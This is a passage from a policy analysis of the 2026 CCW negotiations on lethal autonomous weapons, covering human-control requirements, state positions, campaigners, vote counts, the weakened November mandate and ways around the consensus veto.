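One draft would have allowed indirect control provided that people determined, from the anticipated effects, that an attack would comply with IHL. Norway worried that this could make a decision before launch sufficient, although attackers have a duty of constant care and may have to reassess an attack if circumstances change. Ireland had proposed that people must keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation, and Norway wanted to add that this includes cases where changing circumstances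 require a new judgement. Singapore had already objected that Ireland's wording seemed to imply constant control, which contradicted the idea of autonomy. Norway answered that people need this capacity only when the law requires a judgement, which seems right. If the law never requires a judgement in the few seconds before a missile hits a ship, Norway's rule does not require an intervention then either.

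Türkiye says that control and human judgement add no legal standard to IHL. The ICRC agrees that control over effects is not a new rule, but argues that it already follows from the duty to anticipate, direct and limit the effects of weapons. The two positions sound alike but would lead to different results. If control is only a way of complying with IHL, an army that buys munitions it cannot recall after launch breaks no rule until it uses one unlawfully. A treaty that made the means of control a duty in itself would put the army in breach much earlier, possibly before the munitions had killed anyone.

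### Duties and options

Russia agrees that human control helps to ensure compliance with IHL, but says that each state should choose the forms and methods of that control. Part of this is sensible, because a single time limit would not suit every weapon. A ship's missile defence may have to stay active for weeks, while a munition over a battlefield might need a limit of minutes.

But nobody had proposed such a figure. As the ICRC pointed out, the draft measures set no maximum area or time and left the details to vary from case to case. Russia's position would even let a state choose no time limit at all. Canada and Israel also treated the measures as tools to choose according to context, whereas Pakistan said that they were not a menu. The chair's draft avoided both "must" and "optional". Norway called this clever, but Bangladesh thought it might turn essential safeguards into options. In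 June, the *Scenario Compendium* (2026) from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, had noted that states had not agreed on shared measures to ensure compliance, and a list from which each state can choose does not really provide that agreement.

The choice between "must" and "should" raises the same problem. Türkiye accepted "must" in the paragraph on legal reviews, as it did in the prohibitions, because it took the word to restate existing obligations. Stop Killer Robots wanted the measures on testing and review to become legal requirements themselves, so its *Box IV* (2026) asked the GGE in March to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations" from that part.

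States readily accept "must" for duties they already have, so new limits tend to get "should". This has some merit, because a detailed recommendation may influence military manuals more than a binding rule that is too vague to apply. The September text is not binding whichever word it uses, but its wording will matter if states base a protocol on it, because a government that accepted only "should" on deactivation can then object that "must" is a new demand.

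### Checking limits that lie in software and orders

Even a binding limit would be hard to verify. A munition that searches 10 square kilometres for an hour may differ from one that searches 100 for ten hours only in its settings and the commander's orders. An inspector who counts munitions in a depot sees neither, and the army can change the software after the inspector leaves. Türkiye put on record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. Few armies would want to share them, because an enemy who knew the target profile could build decoys to match it.

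Physical limits are easier to check. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition detects and engages a single target and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. Inspectors can count the submunitions and examine the mechanism. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly require a self-destruct timer that users cannot reset, which would limit T in the calculation. A limit on c is much harder to build into the hardware because c depends on where a commander sends the weapon.

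Supporters of the second tier can fairly reply that inspectors cannot verify compliance with most of IHL in advance either. Nobody checks an artillery officer's assessment of proportionality before the guns fire, and the law relies on training, discipline and later investigation. But investigators of an autonomous attack would need to know the weapon's settings at launch, its software version and the sensor readings that triggered the strike. A duty of traceability could have obliged armies to keep such records, but the GGE removed it in September, along with other duties. The United States has suggested voluntary exchanges about how states carry out their obligations. These would help governments learn from each other but would not reveal a looser setting that an army wanted to keep secret.

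## Supporters, opponents and the state of the negotiations

By late 2026 most parties to the CCW wanted to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, but the United States and Russia did not. Several other military powers cared more about who would join a treaty than about what it would contain.

### Where governments stand

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama have pushed for the fastest timetable. In October 2026 this cross-regional group proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year. It argued that states should settle their remaining disagreements while negotiating, instead of discussing them again first. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report on the conference documents, says that members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, also asked for a binding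 instrument without delay.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom were willing to work on an instrument and decide later whether it would be legally binding. According to the United Nations transcript of the September preparatory meeting, France was ready for a mandate to negotiate but would accept another kind if consensus required it. Germany wanted a "meaningful instrument", and the United Kingdom wanted a mandate that built on the GGE's report and preserved the consensus behind it.

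India wants the GGE to have more time to deliberate and to spend some of it comparing how states apply the agreed elements at home. Türkiye regards those elements as restating its existing obligations and doesn't want them to lead to a treaty. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons that operate with no human involvement, but asked for "effective rules" instead of legally binding ones. In September 2026 it still wanted rules on which all 128 parties could reach consensus.

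China's position is less clear. It supports the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW, but it abstained in October when the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted on negotiations. In 2022 it proposed a two-tier scheme that would ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. The ban would cover almost nothing, because it would apply only to lethal weapons that run without any human intervention, cannot be switched off, kill indiscriminately and also teach themselves new behaviour.

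In a working paper of 4 November, the United States said it prefers a non-binding document because states can revise it as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. It proposed a five-year mandate, with a first version of the document by the end of 2029 and a report to the parties in 2031. Russia wants no new restrictions and said in September that the GGE "should remain a forum for discussions".

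### What the counts measure

On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on a resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on LAWS. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 states voted in favour, nine abstained, and Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. A similar resolution had won 156 votes a year earlier. But an instrument need not be binding, so a government could vote for the resolution and still prefer voluntary guidelines.

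Far fewer states support a binding treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the middle of the November conference, counts states that supported a binding protocol or were open to one. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, 70 of which were CCW parties and could therefore take part in the CCW's decisions.

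None of these numbers measures how many governments would accept every ban the ICRC proposes. A state could be among the 98 and still want a protocol that outlaws only what IHL already forbids.

### The campaigners

Stop Killer Robots wanted the November conference to set a one-year deadline. It called any mandate aiming for less than a protocol "a meaningless waste of resources".

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, came to the subject through AI researchers, thousands of whom signed its 2015 open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Signatories of its 2018 pledge promised not to take part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. FLI is best known for *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film, followed by a sequel in 2021, in which swarms of palm-sized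 drones recognise people's faces and kill them with small explosive charges. Paul Scharre, an American analyst of military technology, objected that the first film assumed governments would mass-produce such drones and that nobody would develop defences against them.

FLI's letter proposed banning a different set of weapons from the ICRC. A border sentry gun is arguably defensive, so the letter's ban might not have covered it, but the ICRC would prohibit it. A munition that hunts tanks out of its operator's reach is offensive, so the ban might have covered it, but the ICRC would allow it within tight limits. The two organisations now campaign together. Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a September forum in New York that both cosponsored with six governments and others. Ministers and UN officials there called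 for talks on a binding instrument to begin in November.

FLI also commissions opinion polls. In one by the survey company Dynata, which FLI published in October 2026, 94% of British respondents supported an international treaty to control the use of AI weapons. Support in France and Germany was similarly strong. Løvold reports these results without the sample size or the exact question, which readers would need to judge the 94% figure. Even if the figure is accurate, a government cannot learn from it whether voters want a ban on machines that attack people or only limits on their use, because support for "control" could mean either.

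### The case against a treaty, and the replies

Russia and the United States say that existing law is enough, but they and other governments also object on policy grounds. The United States argues in its working paper that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians. This is a good argument against a total ban, but a weaker one against the two-tier approach, which would leave many precise weapons in service. Precision also helps only when the weapon is aimed at the right target. The argument is strongest against the proposed ban on anti-personnel weapons, which would lead to more civilian deaths if machines turned out to be better than soldiers at sparing civilians.

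India worries about stigma, and told the preparatory meeting that rules should not impede legitimate research or peaceful uses. A weapons treaty would not forbid software that helps a rescue drone find a lost hiker, but a company might still avoid work that looks too close to targeting. Supporters regard some stigma as an advantage. Human Rights Watch (2023) argued that treaties influence even states that stay outside them, partly by stigmatising the weapons. The practical answer to India is to draft the treaty carefully, so that the stigma attaches to particular weapons and uses.

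India also said that states "inhabit different security realities". A country with a hostile neighbour and a front line where communications are jammed has more use for these weapons than Panama, which has no army. However, Stop Killer Robots pointed out that Brazil's November 2025 paper had support from states that had declared a military interest in autonomous weapons. Since each CCW party chooses which protocols to join, India could let others negotiate one and stay out, but it would still face pressure to follow a rule that most other countries had accepted.

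The objection that troubles supporters most is that the main military powers would not join. Singapore called a binding instrument the "gold standard", but said that one without the states that develop and operate these weapons could hardly be effective. 日本時事新聞 similarly argues that a protocol without China, Russia and North Korea would bind Japan while leaving its neighbours' weapons unrestricted.

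The history of the mine ban supports both sides. The United States never joined the 1997 treaty, yet it hardly used anti-personnel mines over the next two decades. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving the treaty, largely because they feared Russia, which had never joined. A ban can change the behaviour of outsiders that have little need of the weapon, but members are much more likely to leave if they expect to fight an outsider that uses it. European governments would probably face that problem from the start, because autonomous drones are already in use in Ukraine.

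### From the missed deadline to the September report

In October 2023 Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly appealed to states to conclude a treaty by 2026. The following month, the CCW's parties gave the GGE a smaller task. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes the mandate, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The GGE had until 2026 to do this, so the parties had scheduled no treaty negotiations before that year.

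Supporters tried to speed up the process. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the rolling text was already a sufficient basis for negotiations. These countries argued their case in a paper to the parties' annual meeting in November, which described the two-tier approach as widely supported. Reaching Critical Will reports that the meeting lasted 31 minutes and did not include the general debate. In August 2026, Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal, now asking states to conclude negotiations as soon as possible.

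The GGE adopted its set of elements by consensus on 4 September. At the preparatory meeting a few days later, France said that the report confirmed the "double approach" of prohibitions and regulations, and Spain agreed. Cuba listed it among the things that the report had failed to reflect. They disagree largely because the report keeps the two-part structure but its prohibitions add little to existing law. Austria called the result "quite below our expectations" and complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

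One of those changes seems to have removed the ban on using LAWS whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. Türkiye was still referring to the paragraph on prohibitions hours before the adoption. But Brazil said afterwards that the final version failed to recognise this prohibition, and the ICRC said that a ban on unpredictable weapons was "not retained in the final text". The paragraph therefore probably survived without this ban. An army that uses such a weapon may still violate IHL, but the agreed elements no longer state this explicitly.

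The second-tier limits may have fared a little better than the summer's drafts suggested. 日本時事新聞 lists adopted measures that include appropriate limits on the type of target and the scale of operations, as well as limits on duration and area. It also mentions safeguards against biased data and against operators trusting a machine's output too readily.

The elements committed no one to a next step, because the GGE left the decision about its future to the Review Conference in November. The ICRC's delegate told the preparatory meeting that the old mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done", and that the only sensible step left was to create the instrument. Ireland said that a majority of the parties had called the week before for negotiations.

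### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the conference's committee on new weapons, circulated a draft mandate on 23 October. It provided for 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda the same day. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes a dispute over the rights of observers. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report, says that some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

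*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. Schialer's plan had majority support early in the week, but by Thursday evening its main provisions were all in square brackets, which mark text that is not agreed. "Consider and formulate" appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". A new proposal on Friday afternoon used the term "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain.

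The majority then gave way, first accepting an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol" instead of a protocol, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the text on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had been replaced by "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

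Løvold favours a treaty, but other reports support much of this account. According to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the conference's president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and had settled on "elaborate". Reuters describes hours of wrangling over a few words and says that Russia's opposition weakened the outcome. It also names the United States and Israel as opponents of binding rules. Løvold is the only source for the claim that "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed at Russia's request, although the Japanese summary of the final document is consistent with it. Løvold's headline blames the United States as much as Russia, but in the account itself Russia made the objections in the last hours.

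The question of two tiers remained open after those words were dropped. Thöni told AFP that the coming work should establish which weapons IHL forbids and which ones states can regulate instead. This is still the two-tier approach, though the first tier may include only weapons that IHL already forbids.

### The mandate for 2027 and 2028

The decision gives the GGE two years to produce an instrument whose legal status is open. The instrument is to set out which principles and requirements of IHL apply to LAWS and how states should carry them out. The GGE will also consider whether the law needs to be codified or developed.

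| | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States' proposal | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Group of seven's proposal | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer's proposal | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision of November 2026 | Instrument of undecided status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The GGE will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. Its chair will report on progress to the parties' meeting of 10–12 November, and the full report is due in 2028. The GGE will have 20 days of meetings over the two years, whereas it needed 30 to agree on the elements alone.

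The new task is a step forward from listing elements, and the vague word "instrument" need not prevent a treaty. In 2002 the CCW's parties decided to negotiate an "instrument" on unexploded ordnance left after wars, and a year later they adopted a binding protocol, though no party was then determined to stop them.

Consensus is the bigger obstacle. The GGE must recommend whether the parties should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol, and one objection can block that recommendation. Even if the GGE recommends a protocol, any one party can still block its adoption. The mandate also leaves open whether the instrument will prohibit any weapon that is legal today. A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters that the result was "disappointing" but "could have been much worse". The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

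### Ways round the veto

Some supporters have concluded that they should negotiate outside the CCW. Løvold says so outright, and Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials want states to be prepared to consider it. Human Rights Watch (2022) made the case four years earlier, citing the CCW's reliance on consensus and its lack of a common purpose and deadlines.

One route to negotiations is Article 8 of the convention. Stop Killer Robots explains that any party can propose a protocol in writing, and the UN Secretary-General must then ask the other parties for their views. If a majority agrees, currently 65 states, a negotiating conference open to every country follows. The 70 parties that favoured negotiations in September would be enough, if they all replied. Panama has already shown interest. But Article 8 also requires such a conference to adopt protocols in the same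 manner as the convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980, so Russia could argue that it can still veto a protocol.

A group of willing states could instead write a treaty on its own, as happened with anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The treaty could then include the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that attack people without needing Russian or American agreement. But the most important military powers would be absent, and perhaps some supporters of a treaty would be too. South Africa wants a mandate to negotiate, yet it warned in September against moving the subject out of the CCW. India and South Korea also fear competing sets of rules.

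The General Assembly is a middle option, since it decides by vote and includes all UN members. At an Assembly meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2025, many states called for a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). The Assembly can also adopt a treaty that a few states have blocked elsewhere, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013. After Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented consensus at the final negotiating conference, supporters took the draft to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined the treaty seven years later. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Russia has not joined.
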